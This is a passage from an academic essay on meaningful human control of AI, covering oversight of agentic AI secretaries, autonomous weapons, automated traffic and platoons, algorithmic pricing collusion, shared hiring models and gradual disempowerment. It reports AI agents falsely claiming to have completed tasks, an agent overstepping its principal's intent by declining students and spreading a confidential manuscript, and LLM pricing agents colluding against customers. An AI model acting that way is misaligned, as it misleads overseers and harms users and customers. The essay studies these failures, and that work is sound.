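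He sees three possible responses. Defenders of the framework could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would conflict with many moral theories. They could go back to motivating reasons and find another justification for the framework. Or they could use tracing instead of tracking to decide who is responsible, which he finds the most plausible option. This last option also handles the case of the commander well, since she is clearly responsible under the tracing condition regardless of tracking. However, assigning responsibility would then depend on finding a person who meets that condition.

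### Setting the terms for an AI agent in advance

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote before AI agents could manage someone's correspondence. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the two conditions to such agents. In its example, the head of a research group has an AI secretary that sorts her messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and turns down unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour.

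She could approve every action before the agent takes it, but then she would be making all the decisions again and would have little reason to use the agent. She could instead review its general results now and then, but the harm may already have happened by the time she can see a harmful pattern.

Baum and colleagues describe two such patterns. In the first, the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a sensible reason such as a scheduling conflict. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision. The researcher considers mentoring an important part of her job and would have objected if she had noticed. In the second, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to several colleagues. Each has a good reason to see it, but together the copies spread confidential work much further than she would allow. In both cases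 the agent responds well to the proximal reasons for each action but fails to track her distal reasons.

A human secretary might have known better. Employees learn an organisation's unwritten commitments through training and experience, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on an AI agent to learn in these ways, so the person it acts for has to make her distal reasons explicit beforehand. They call the result a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content:

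- **Purposes.** What the agent should pursue, and which aims come first when they conflict.
- **Limits of authority.** Which actions, data and contacts are allowed.
- **Considerations.** The values, professional commitments and institutional rules that the agent should weigh when more specific instructions don't settle a case.
- **Triggers for escalation.** When the agent must hand a decision back, for instance because it is very uncertain or the stakes are high.

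The researcher's agenda might tell the agent to prioritise students' requests for supervision and to ask her before sending out unpublished work. She would then read records of what the agent did, look for patterns and revise the agenda. Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a complete agenda at the first attempt. The researcher might only realise how much mentoring matters to her when she sees how many students the agent has turned away. The agent still needs human oversight in real time, at the points the agenda specifies.

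Some conflicts may be hard to settle in any agenda, such as when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that cases where reasons don't determine what to do are a problem for both tracking and tracing.

Baum and colleagues list four ways in which this kind of oversight can fail. In a specification failure, the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable, perhaps because the researcher forgot to mention students. In a translation failure, the agenda is good, but the software can't put it into a form the agent can use. In a compliance failure, the agent does not follow the agenda. In an inspection failure, nobody properly compares the agent's record with the agenda. The researcher is responsible for a poor agenda or careless inspection. The company that supplies the agent is responsible for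 failures of translation and compliance, and for records that nobody could have understood.

Harm can occur even when nobody did anything wrong, as when a confidential draft leaks in a way no one could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that the researcher still owes the affected collaborator an explanation, because the researcher took on a role that included guarding against leaks and had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict answerability and distinguish it from blame, since the explanation may show that the researcher did nothing wrong. As with the drunk driver, they look back to an earlier moment, but here the person need not have been at fault even then. They add that the researcher and the supplier can both be fully answerable for the same harm.

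Baum and colleagues answer Veluwenkamp's worry about reasons that belong to everyone. Everyone may have some reason to care about students, but the researcher has a particular obligation to hers because she supervises them. An agenda built on obligations like this shows whose reasons the agent is tracking. The answer works, but they acknowledge that it limits the framework to cases where someone has a role that creates such obligations.

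Baum and colleagues also warn that an organisation could write agendas and hold inspections for show, without changing what its agents do. They cite tests in which agents reported completing tasks that they hadn't completed. They say that people who can't properly specify, inspect and correct an agent's behaviour should put off using it where the risks are high.

### Extending the will or offloading it

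Wood (2026), a philosopher who writes mainly about weapons, thinks the tracking condition sets too high a standard for machines. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps his office at what feels to him like 72°F (22°C). One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature. A colleague whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous is coming to visit. The thermostat does not respond to this moral reason for keeping the room warm, but Wood says he still controls it and has simply forgotten about his colleague. He adds that international law does not require weapons to track moral reasons.

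Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the relevant system includes Wood. The thermostat doesn't need to detect the illness if Wood can be relied on to turn up the heat. When he forgets, he still controls the device, but the office as a whole fails to respond to the reason that matters most to his visitor.

Wood replaces tracking with the question of whether a machine extends its user's will. His example is an autonomous weapon that can tell tanks from cars but might mistake a bulldozer for a tank. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it out only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be at work. She can also set a time limit and decide which sensor readings have to agree before it fires. Nobody can intervene after she launches it, but Wood still calls it a *will-extending* system, because she understands it well enough to foresee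 roughly what it will do and has narrowed the range of possible results. He cares that a human sets the rules for firing, even if no human is involved when the weapon fires.

A *will-offloading* system is one to which people hand over their own judgement. Wood's main example is software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. The software can't attack anything, and a human makes every final decision. But people tend to trust a computer's recommendation, and seeing it before they have thought the matter through shapes how they think. Someone who approves whatever the software suggests is no longer really deciding. Wood doesn't claim that all such software has this effect, since design and training make a difference.

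Being present at a system's decisions is neither necessary nor sufficient for a person to exercise their will through it. Much depends on how they use the system. A researcher who writes her own agenda and checks the results is using her AI secretary to extend her will. If she takes her priorities from it and stops questioning its answers, she is offloading her will onto it.

In his defence of autonomous weapons, Wood says that if a weapon destroys a bulldozer by mistake, the commander still controlled it, just as a soldier controls a grenade without controlling where every fragment goes. Using a risky tool does not mean that one lacks control of the tool, he writes, "only that one does not control outcomes". That may be enough to make the commander responsible for launching the weapon, but it offers little to people who care mainly about outcomes or want a say in what happens to them.

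All these accounts assume an identifiable system with identifiable people behind it. Tracking depends on how a particular system would behave if the reasons or the facts were different. Tracing means finding a person among those who designed or use that system. Wood asks whether the system extends its user's will. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow a whole society to be a controller, but still of a given system.

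Baum and colleagues explicitly limit their account to one person who supervises one or more agents. They leave out agents that negotiate with one another, oversight shared by several people, and agents that act for an institution. They think the methods of supervision could be adapted to several people, but that responsibility is much harder to extend. In the insurance example, no single firm's software determines the number of trained assessors in the trade, and nobody designed or deployed whatever does.

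## Road traffic as an extension to many actors

What happens at a crossing depends on drivers, cyclists, pedestrians, the companies that program automated cars, and the authority that makes the rules. Nobody designs a city's traffic as a single product, but researchers from a project on automated driving at Delft University of Technology have treated it as one system and asked how it could be under meaningful human control.

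### Three ways for cars and people to share a street

People and automated cars have trouble predicting what the other will do. A pedestrian who wants to cross looks for signs that a driver is slowing down, and an automated car may not give the signs she is used to. Once people learn that these cars always brake, some will take advantage of it by walking out in front of them whenever they like or by holding up traffic on purpose.

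The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids discussed three strategies for coordinating automated cars with human drivers. The Delft researchers extend these strategies to pedestrians and cyclists, and find that each has a serious drawback.

One strategy is to make automated cars drive more like people. A car might go slightly over the speed limit where everyone else does, so that the driver behind is less tempted to overtake dangerously. But the manufacturer would then be setting aside a limit that has democratic authority. Human drivers break rules too, and the law sometimes excuses them, but a car that speeds because most drivers speed has no such excuse. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a collision, for example, has a good reason, does no more than she needs to, and can explain herself to a judge.

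People could instead adapt to the cars. Speed limiters would make drivers more predictable, and a wearable device could buzz when a pedestrian was about to do something risky. These measures would reduce freedom and privacy. They also seem unfair to pedestrians, who never chose to have automated cars on the road.

The remaining strategy is for the car to hand difficult situations back to its driver. The driver then stays answerable, but often unfairly, because people are bad at taking over suddenly after a long time with nothing to do. A driver who has to stay alert also loses much of the benefit of automation.

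The Delft researchers argue that all these problems come at least partly from control that is missing or held by the wrong people. When cars imitate drivers, manufacturers make decisions that belong to the legislature. When people have to adapt to cars, the state or designers gain control over their movements. A driver who must take over without warning has control of the car but can't exercise it well.

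A city that treats the problem as one of who controls what can look for an arrangement that gives control to different people in different situations. If it sees only a coordination problem, it has to choose a strategy, or a mixture of strategies, and accept the drawbacks. Some drawbacks are less clearly about control, though. A pedestrian might object to a buzzing wristband because it records where she goes, even if she remained free to ignore it.

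### In control while asleep

The Delft researchers hold that a whole system is under control as long as it responds to the reasons of one or more people who meet the tracing condition, even if those people are doing nothing at the time. An engineer who wrote a car's software and an official who set the speed limit can both be in control of the car when it brakes while they are asleep. Their causal link to the braking may be very weak, but that matters less than whether their reasons explain it.

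This is plausible for the official, because tracking concerns what would happen if her reasons changed. If she decided the limit near a school was too high, she could lower it and the cars would slow down. It is much less plausible once she has retired. The cars may still obey her limit, but they would no longer respond if she changed her mind. So people can control a system without doing anything, but only if it would still respond to a change in their reasons.

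The phrase "one or more" also makes the definition easy to meet. A city's traffic would meet it even if it responded only to the mayor's wish to get to work quickly, as long as the mayor understood the system and accepted responsibility for it. The Delft researchers want more than that, so in their worked example they try to make the system respond to as many people as possible.

The example is a zebra crossing. They arrange the people involved in a pyramid with four levels:

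1. Pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, at the bottom.
2. Drivers and passengers.
3. The designers of the vehicles.
4. The road authority, at the top, which also stands for the law and wider social values.

The system should respond to the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of all the levels above. Normally this is the pedestrian, so when she crosses lawfully, the cars stop. If a driver refuses to stop, his car overrides him, because his reasons conflict with the law. If a pedestrian stands in the road just to block traffic, she loses her priority and the people in the cars can decide what to do. They might honk, steer carefully around her or leave it to the car. They can't run her over, since the system still responds to the authority's concern for safety.

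The researchers chose to put pedestrians before drivers because pedestrians are more vulnerable and suffer more from a lack of control. The framework doesn't settle whose values should come first. It also requires a lot of the cars, which would have to distinguish someone blocking the road on purpose from someone walking slowly. The researchers suggest that clever street design could handle part of this task.

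Tracing raises a further difficulty. The researchers say that designers should ensure the system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the knowledge or awareness to be controllers, and they propose teaching pedestrians about automated traffic. But a car has to stop for a four-year-old. Under the researchers' account, it can do so only because the road authority wants children to be safe, so the child is protected but has no control. The same may be true of many adults.

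### Trucks that drive as one

A truck platoon is a smaller case, in which several trucks linked by radio drive close together and the followers automatically copy the leader's speed and sometimes its steering. The short gaps reduce air resistance and save fuel.

In *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018) imagine a platoon on its way from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. The leader dislikes the signposted exit and plans to take the next one, but tells nobody. A few of the drivers behind him notice, grab the wheel and leave at the signposted exit. The others follow him and end up stuck in a provincial town. The head of the company fires everyone who arrived late, since any of them could have turned the wheel.

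Calvert and colleagues think he is wrong about the followers. Each truck responded to its driver's proximal reasons, because it would turn if the driver steered, but not to the driver's distal reason, which was to reach the port by the planned route. They say that even the drivers who got off in time were lucky and did not have meaningful control. They suggest that a truck should follow the leader only while the leader's reasons are compatible with those of its own driver, and otherwise leave the platoon automatically, so that more automation would give the followers more control.

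These drivers all work for one company and want to reach the same place. But a driver can also ask to join a platoon he meets on the motorway, whose trucks may belong to different owners. One owner might want to go fast to meet a delivery slot, another to go slowly to save fuel, and a third to keep a wider gap because the load is fragile, but the platoon can have only one speed. The proposed remedy still works, because a truck that leaves loses some fuel savings but still reaches its destination. It would work much less well if leaving the platoon put the truck's owner out of business.

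Human control can also be lost through the way trucks in a platoon interact. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) describes three trucks approaching roadworks. The lead driver expects his truck to change lanes automatically, realises late that it won't, and swerves. The manoeuvre is too sharp for the second truck to copy, so its system hands control to its driver, who has 1.5 seconds to react. He crashes into the roadworks and the third truck follows. In a simulator experiment that the paper cites, 22 professional truck drivers needed two to three seconds on average to take back control, even when they had been monitoring the system.

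A driver or system was operating each truck at every moment. But the lead driver misunderstood the system, the following drivers had no time to act, and the designers had never intended the system for this situation. This lack of meaningful human control existed before the crash, when the platoon seemed to be running well.

### Putting a number on control

The Delft researchers hold that control comes in degrees, which suggests that it is measurable. In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) tried to measure it for an automated car overtaking a cyclist on a city street. They define the degree of meaningful human control as tracking plus tracing.

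Tracking is the sum of two values, one for the human reason to be safe and one for the human reason to have a short journey. The safety value lies between 0 and 1. It rises with the car's distance from the cyclist and from the centre line, and falls as the car goes faster. The journey value falls the longer the car takes to pass and the further its speed is from the driver's preferred speed.

Tracing is knowledge multiplied by capacity, on the ground that neither is any use without the other. Knowledge starts at 0.4 and approaches 1 as the car meets more cyclists. Capacity is 1 for a car with a clean record and falls with the share of attempts in which the cyclist moved into the car's path. If that happened one time in ten, capacity would be 0.9. The car overtakes when

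2 × knowledge × capacity × safety > journey value.

A long wait lowers the journey value, so the car eventually accepts a less comfortable gap.

Across 200 simulated encounters, conflicts became rarer and the score rose. But part of that rise was guaranteed, because the formula increases knowledge with every encounter, whatever the car has learned. Because the score adds tracking to tracing, a high value for one can also make up for a low value for the other, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require both. Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that the sum and the equal weights are arbitrary. They leave out social norms, values and the law as too complex. They also measure a single vehicle because the whole traffic system is too complicated to capture, so the score omits most of what makes traffic a case of many actors.

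In simulator experiments, Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, found that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking but are not enough on their own to infer tracing. An economy produces a lot of behavioural data, such as prices and hiring figures. If Suryana's finding carries over, these data alone could not show whether anyone understands the outcomes and accepts responsibility for them.

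### From the crossing to the market

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) proposes a framework for any autonomous system, based on a review of work on weapons, driving and healthcare, none of which is a market. Traffic has a public authority that writes the rules, an aim most people share, a bounded area and visible accidents. Markets have these features to very different degrees.

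Markets, like roads, have lawmakers and regulators, and these can be powerful. A regulator could order each of the twenty claims firms to keep training newcomers, much as a road authority orders cars to stop at a crossing. But traffic law covers nearly every manoeuvre, while market law mostly forbids certain methods, such as fraud and price-fixing, and leaves the overall result open. Suppose the rule from the zebra crossing were applied to the claims firms, ranking the law highest and the owners lowest. An owner who stops training breaks no law, so the system should respond to his reasons, and likewise to those of the other nineteen. If all twenty stop training, the trade loses its skills even though everyone has complied with the rule.

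Without any authority, as in some dealings across borders, the rule could not even settle conflicts, because it settles them by identifying whose reasons clash with those of a higher level. The authority can also change the result. The crossing seems under control largely because somebody can rewrite its rules and the cars will follow them. This power is regulative control, although the framework grew out of a theory of guidance control. The reply therefore succeeds for any market where a regulator has this power over the outcome in question. Even then, the regulator has to know what to aim for, whom to regulate and when something has gone wrong.

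Nearly everyone on a road wants to arrive without a collision. The Delft researchers rely on this when they say that giving control to pedestrians takes none away from others, as long as their interests and values are aligned. In a market, people's interests and values often aren't aligned. A buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one, and a firm may want its rival's customers. Without a shared aim, a system that responds more to one side will often respond less to the other, and somebody has to choose between them. Even a shared aim isn't enough, since all twenty owners wanted the trade to have experienced assessors.

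A road crossing is a bounded place, where one can list everybody involved and see what they are doing. Driverless metros are more closed off, with separate tracks and sometimes doors along the platform. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) reports no known major accident on them caused primarily by a failure of automation. Some markets also have clear limits, such as a stock exchange that can suspend trading. But an insurer can send its claims to a firm abroad, whose software may come from a third country, and the effects may reach builders and homeowners who have never heard of either. Without a boundary, it is unclear whose reasons the system should track, and a regulator may have authority over only some of the people who matter.

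A crash happens at a known time and place. Calvert and colleagues describe how it can lead to improvements: investigators find a gap in control, the public demands new rules, and manufacturers change their designs or update their software. Some market failures are just as visible, such as a run on a bank. The claims firms, however, lose their assessors over thirty years, and no single day marks the accident, so nothing prompts the authority to act while experienced people are still there to teach. A regulator could count trainees every year, much as airlines report minor incidents, but it would have to suspect that the number mattered before anyone felt the loss.

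## Tracking when an outcome comes from many separate delegations

Every AI system in the twenty claims firms did what its owner wanted, yet the trade still lost its skills. A simpler example with numbers shows that this can happen without a fault in any one firm, such as a short-sighted owner or software that missed a warning. Even if every system tracks its owner's reasons perfectly, the combined result may not track anyone's reasons.

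### Ten firms and a shared pool of skill

Suppose ten firms hire from the same pool of skilled people. Each firm can delegate a task to an AI system and gain b = $3 million a year. But people learn their skills by doing that task, so each delegation shrinks the pool and costs every firm, including the one that delegated, an amount c. Every owner knows these figures, and every system does its task exactly as its owner wants.

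An owner deciding whether to delegate compares the gain of 3 with the harm to their own firm, c. The other nine firms' choices don't affect this comparison, because their delegations harm the owner by the same amount either way. So each firm delegates whenever c is below 3. But each delegation brings the ten firms a gain of 3 and a total harm of 10c, so it leaves the group worse off whenever c exceeds 0.3.

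| Cost of one delegation to each firm (c) | Effect of a firm's own delegation on that firm (3 − c) | What the firms do | Result for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.9 | All delegate | +2 |
| 0.5 | +2.5 | All delegate | −2 |
| 1 | +2 | All delegate | −7 |
| 2.9 | +0.1 | All delegate | −26 |
| 3.1 | −0.1 | None delegate | 0 |

Between 0.3 and 3 the harm can grow tenfold without changing what anyone does. Nozick's test, which asks whether a result would have been different if the facts had been, gives opposite answers for the parts and the whole:

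- *If delegating cost this firm more than it gained, the firm would not delegate.* This is true of all ten firms.
- *If delegating cost the ten firms together more than it gained them, they would not delegate.* This is false for every value of c between 0.3 and 3.

When c is 1, all ten owners would prefer that nobody delegated, and all ten know it. More capable software would not help. If it raised the gain from delegating from 3 to 6, the firms would ignore any harm between 0.6 and 6, a range twice as wide as before.

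The group eventually responds, since no firm delegates once c passes 3. Under Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for acting on reasons, one such case would be enough, as it was for the man who would leave his house only if it were on fire. That standard is far too weak for judging outcomes. Todd and Tognazzini's stricter requirement, that a person be able to recognise the actual reason against an act, is more suitable. By analogy, the ten firms as a group fail it, because the harm to the group has no effect on what they do.

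The problem gets worse as the number of firms, n, grows. An owner still delegates until the harm to each firm reaches b, but the group is worse off once that harm exceeds b/n. Owners therefore ignore harm between 1.5 and 3 with two firms, and between 0.03 and 3 with a hundred. The problem would also grow if each delegation did a fixed total amount of harm, shared equally among the firms, so that each firm suffered less in a larger industry. The group would be worse off once the total exceeded 3, but ten firms would go on delegating until it reached 30, and a hundred firms until it reached 300.

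The standard economic remedy for this kind of problem, which goes back to Arthur Pigou in 1920, is for an authority to charge each firm for the harm it does to the others, here (n − 1)c, or 9c. A firm then compares its gain of 3 with c + 9c = 10c, the total cost to the group. If c is 0.2, the charge is 1.8, and the firm delegates because it still gains 1. If c is 0.5, the charge is 4.5, and the firm leaves the task to a person because delegating would lose it 2. The remedy doesn't require the owners to care about one another or anyone to change the software.

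Somebody has to keep the charge up to date for it to work, because the outcome tracks the harm only through whoever measures that harm and adjusts the charge. If the authority sets the charge at 1.8 when c is 0.2 and never revises it, firms will delegate until c reaches 1.2, and they will again ignore any harm between 0.3 and 1.2.

A single owner who bought all ten firms would bear the whole cost and wouldn't need a charge. But that owner would also be free to raise prices for customers, whom the example leaves out.

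### Whose reasons should the outcome track?

The ten firms were easy to judge because their owners wanted the same thing. Usually one has to decide whose reasons count, and that decision can change whether the outcome meets the tracking condition.

Suppose an outcome should track the delegators' reasons. If this means what each owner wants for their own firm, given what the others are doing, the ten firms pass at every value of c, because no owner regrets their own choice. On this reading, almost any competitive outcome would count as controlled, including outcomes that everyone involved would pay to avoid. If it means what the owners want for their industry, the ten firms fail. But then a price-fixing cartel would bring a market under better control, because sellers would all like higher prices and competition keeps prices down. Customers are often better off when an outcome does not track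 what the delegators jointly want.

The reasons of everyone affected seem a better choice. Suppose c is 0.5, so that each delegation earns one firm 3, costs the ten firms 5 in total, and saves customers 4. The owners would jointly prefer to stop delegating, but people as a whole gain 2 from each delegation, so a charge of 9c would prevent worthwhile delegations. This answer comes closest to what people who worry about losing control mean, but the public doesn't have a single set of reasons.

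It may not even have a consistent ranking, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Imagine three equally large groups of voters who rank full, partial and no training for newcomers:

- One group prefers full to partial, and partial to none.
- Another prefers partial to none, and none to full.
- The last prefers none to full, and full to partial.

Two-thirds of people prefer full training to partial, two-thirds prefer partial to none, and two-thirds prefer none to full. The majority therefore has no consistent preference for the outcome to track. Adding up gains and losses in money avoids this cycle, but it counts a dollar the same whether it goes to a millionaire or a trainee, which is a moral choice.

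An outcome could instead track a collective decision, such as a law. If a legislature decides that the claims trade must keep 600 assessors, the test is whether the number would change if the legislature chose 400. This test is definite, but most aggregate outcomes are not the subject of any collective decision, so it often cannot be applied. A market might also track a bad decision perfectly, much as an autonomous weapon can serve a commander's unlawful plan. The most workable approach is probably to test whether the outcome tracks a collective decision, and to judge that decision by the reasons of the people it affects.

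### Prices that no one told the software to raise

Pricing is a good place to look for evidence, because many sellers have delegated it to software and researchers can measure the results. Competition normally leads sellers who want profit to keep prices low, as customers want, because a seller who charges too much loses customers to a rival.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether this still happens when programs set the prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each program kept a table that estimated the long-term profit from every price it could charge, given what both sellers had charged in the previous period. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried one at random, and then updated the table. The programs started with no information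 about the market, could not communicate, and were not instructed to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means that the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. Across a wide range of settings, two programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9. In the setting that the researchers studied most closely, the gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

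The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its price too, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. In more than 95% of cases, the original cut was unprofitable. So the programs had learned a strategy that punished price cuts, which is what economists mean by collusion. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, which made punishment impossible, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

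The main reason for doubt was how long the programs took to settle down. In a typical setting, they needed about 850,000 periods, which would be 97 years if they changed prices once an hour. Calvano and colleagues pointed out that prices began to rise much earlier, but presented their work only as a proof of concept.

German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how the stations' margins (the retail price minus the station's costs) changed. Nobody publishes which stations use the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for sudden changes in four measures of a station's pricing: how often it changed prices,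 how fast it reacted to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To account for this, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. There was no such increase at stations without a local competitor. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with places where none had. After adoption, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

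This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps each station judge demand, because a station without competitors would benefit from that too. It fits softer competition much better. Clark and Ershov caution that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any company. They also could not see whether competing stations had bought the same program, in which case the supplier might be coordinating them.

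Language models avoid the problem of slow learning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two competing agents a plain instruction to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or saying that the competitor was a computer. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and the researchers found the same with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

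A few lines in the instructions made a large difference. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, the two sellers earned nearly as much as a monopolist. When they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. When Fish and colleagues inserted a passage about avoiding price wars into an agent's written reasoning, the agent set higher prices, which suggests that concern about price wars was partly responsible for the high prices.

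Other experiments show how easily the effect can disappear. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied how similar the competing agents were:

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents that both value future profit | 22% |
| One that values future profit, one that looks only at the present | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
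| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three similar agents | 36% |
| Four similar agents | 11% |
| Five similar agents | 3% |

Real markets often have more sellers than this, and their software differs in many ways, so the most alarming laboratory figures probably overstate the danger for a typical market. The evidence from petrol stations suggests that the danger is real where a few sellers compete every day.

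*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests pricing agents in a market where high prices should be especially hard to sustain, because the products are identical and every customer buys the cheapest. Most ordinary learning programs ended up near the competitive price, although some needed millions of periods. Language-model agents could keep prices high if they set one price each period and saw the full record of past prices, including their rival's. Agents that worked from summaries and only occasionally updated a set of probabilities for different prices moved towards competition when they faced agents of the same kind.

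In all these cases the software served its owner's wish for profit. But whether customers paid a fair price depended on details such as the wording of an instruction or the format of a price history, which a seller might choose for convenience or to save on computing costs. These details have nothing to do with what buyers want, so the markets resemble the image classifier that responded to snow instead of wolves.

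The owners of the ten firms cannot get what they all want, but the pricing agents get sellers something they could not normally get under competition, at the customers' expense. Tracking therefore improves for the sellers, and it fails only when the customers' reasons are counted.

### Rejected by every employer at once

A similar problem can arise when employers share a screening model. Suppose ten employers each assess applicants in their own way, and each wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in five. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is about one in ten million (0.2^10). Now suppose all ten switch to the same AI model, which wrongly rejects only one in ten. Each employer makes half as many mistakes, but all ten reject the same tenth of qualified applicants.

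The example exaggerates the contrast, because human recruiters share prejudices and so make many of the same mistakes. Still, it shows how each employer's decisions can track applicants' qualifications better while the combined outcome tracks them worse. When human recruiters made the decisions, at least one would almost certainly have let a qualified applicant through.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers can lose as well. In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same candidates, and each can use a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate judgement. Under some conditions each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two firms together hire worse people than if neither had used it. If both rely on the same ranking, the firm that chooses second gets no new assessment of the remaining candidates. The ten-firm problem is similar,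 except that the harm there comes from a loss of skill rather than a loss of variety.

In a 2023 study, Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues looked for shared mistakes among AI systems already in use, across 11 datasets of text, images and speech. They found cases that every available model got wrong. When individual models improved, they did so mostly on cases that other models already got right. The study shows that different models can fail the same people, but it doesn't measure how often employers reject them, because these were not hiring systems.

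Later theoretical work is less bleak for applicants as a group. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg modelled larger labour markets and found that employers who share a model tend to choose weaker candidates, but that more applicants get their first-choice job. Sharing a model doesn't reduce the number of vacancies, so when every employer rejects one person, somebody else gets a job. This does little for the person who keeps getting rejected, especially if the model makes the same mistake every year.

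### What markets do well

Outcomes that nobody directs can still respond to what people want, as prices show. If frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price of coffee rises. People who care less about coffee switch to tea, and growers elsewhere plant more, even if they never hear about the frost. If people lose their taste for coffee, the price falls and growers turn to other crops. The supply of coffee therefore tracks both the facts about harvests and people's wishes. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the same point in 1945 with the example of tin.

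The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, uses this argument to answer fears about AI. It describes the price system as a form of human control that emerges from many people's interactions and that no individual exercises directly. Public policy is a further form of control, which people can use to change results they dislike. On this view, AI is one more technology within an arrangement that has worked for centuries, and it would be a mistake to look for someone who controls the economy as a driver controls a car.

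Pricing software might help markets respond to changing conditions. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, describes evidence that landlords who use it adjust rents more closely to market conditions, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. He also mentions theoretical work in which better forecasts tempt cartel members to undercut the cartel when they expect high demand.

The defence is right that an outcome can be responsive even when no one controls it. It also helps explain why things go wrong with the ten firms, since a firm that destroys skills doesn't pay for the loss to others. Where prices do cover such costs, tracking by each firm can add up to tracking by the market.

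Markets sometimes create the missing price themselves. As experienced assessors became scarce, their pay would rise, giving young people more reason to learn the trade. They might accept low wages while they trained, or even pay a firm to let them practise on routine claims. A firm that gave all its routine claims to AI would lose that income, which would work much like the charge. This might preserve some training in the claims trade, but trainees would have to believe that the skill would still be valuable decades later, and few would if they expected AI to do the work by then.

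Another, more general limit is that a market responds to what people want only if they can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence has done more to keep societies serving people's interests than most of us realise. People influence institutions explicitly, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and implicitly, because economies, states and cultures could not function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

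People are both workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US national output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of people earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer earns a living too. If AI systems take over the work, people stop earning wages and, unless somebody redistributes the profits, have less influence on the market.

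States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator relies on police officers who might refuse an order to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and has less need to attend to its citizens. AI could also do the work of the police and the army, and would not refuse orders.

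The comparison with oil is the most concrete evidence offered, but it is inconclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff it, though, so the example is weak evidence about a state that doesn't need its citizens for that.

Culture has depended on people to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas and customs as competing to spread, and note that a custom that badly harmed its community tended to disappear along with it, which limited the damage a harmful ideology could do. Once AI systems write, recommend and even consume much of the content, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

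They expect competition to drive this process. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower than its rivals, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its neighbours. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* gives the example of a company whose share price plummets after its board overrules its AI systems, which had the better strategy. People would also invest less in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make replacement more likely, as in the claims trade.

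Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy institution tries to correct a failing one, it can simply move the problem. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens who have lost their jobs, those citizens depend on the state for their income, while the state depends on them for very little. They say societies could drift away from human interests even if every AI system did what it was told. The ten-firm model has the same structure, except that its harm is a fixed cost the owners know about, whereas the drift described here also weakens the people who might want to stop it.

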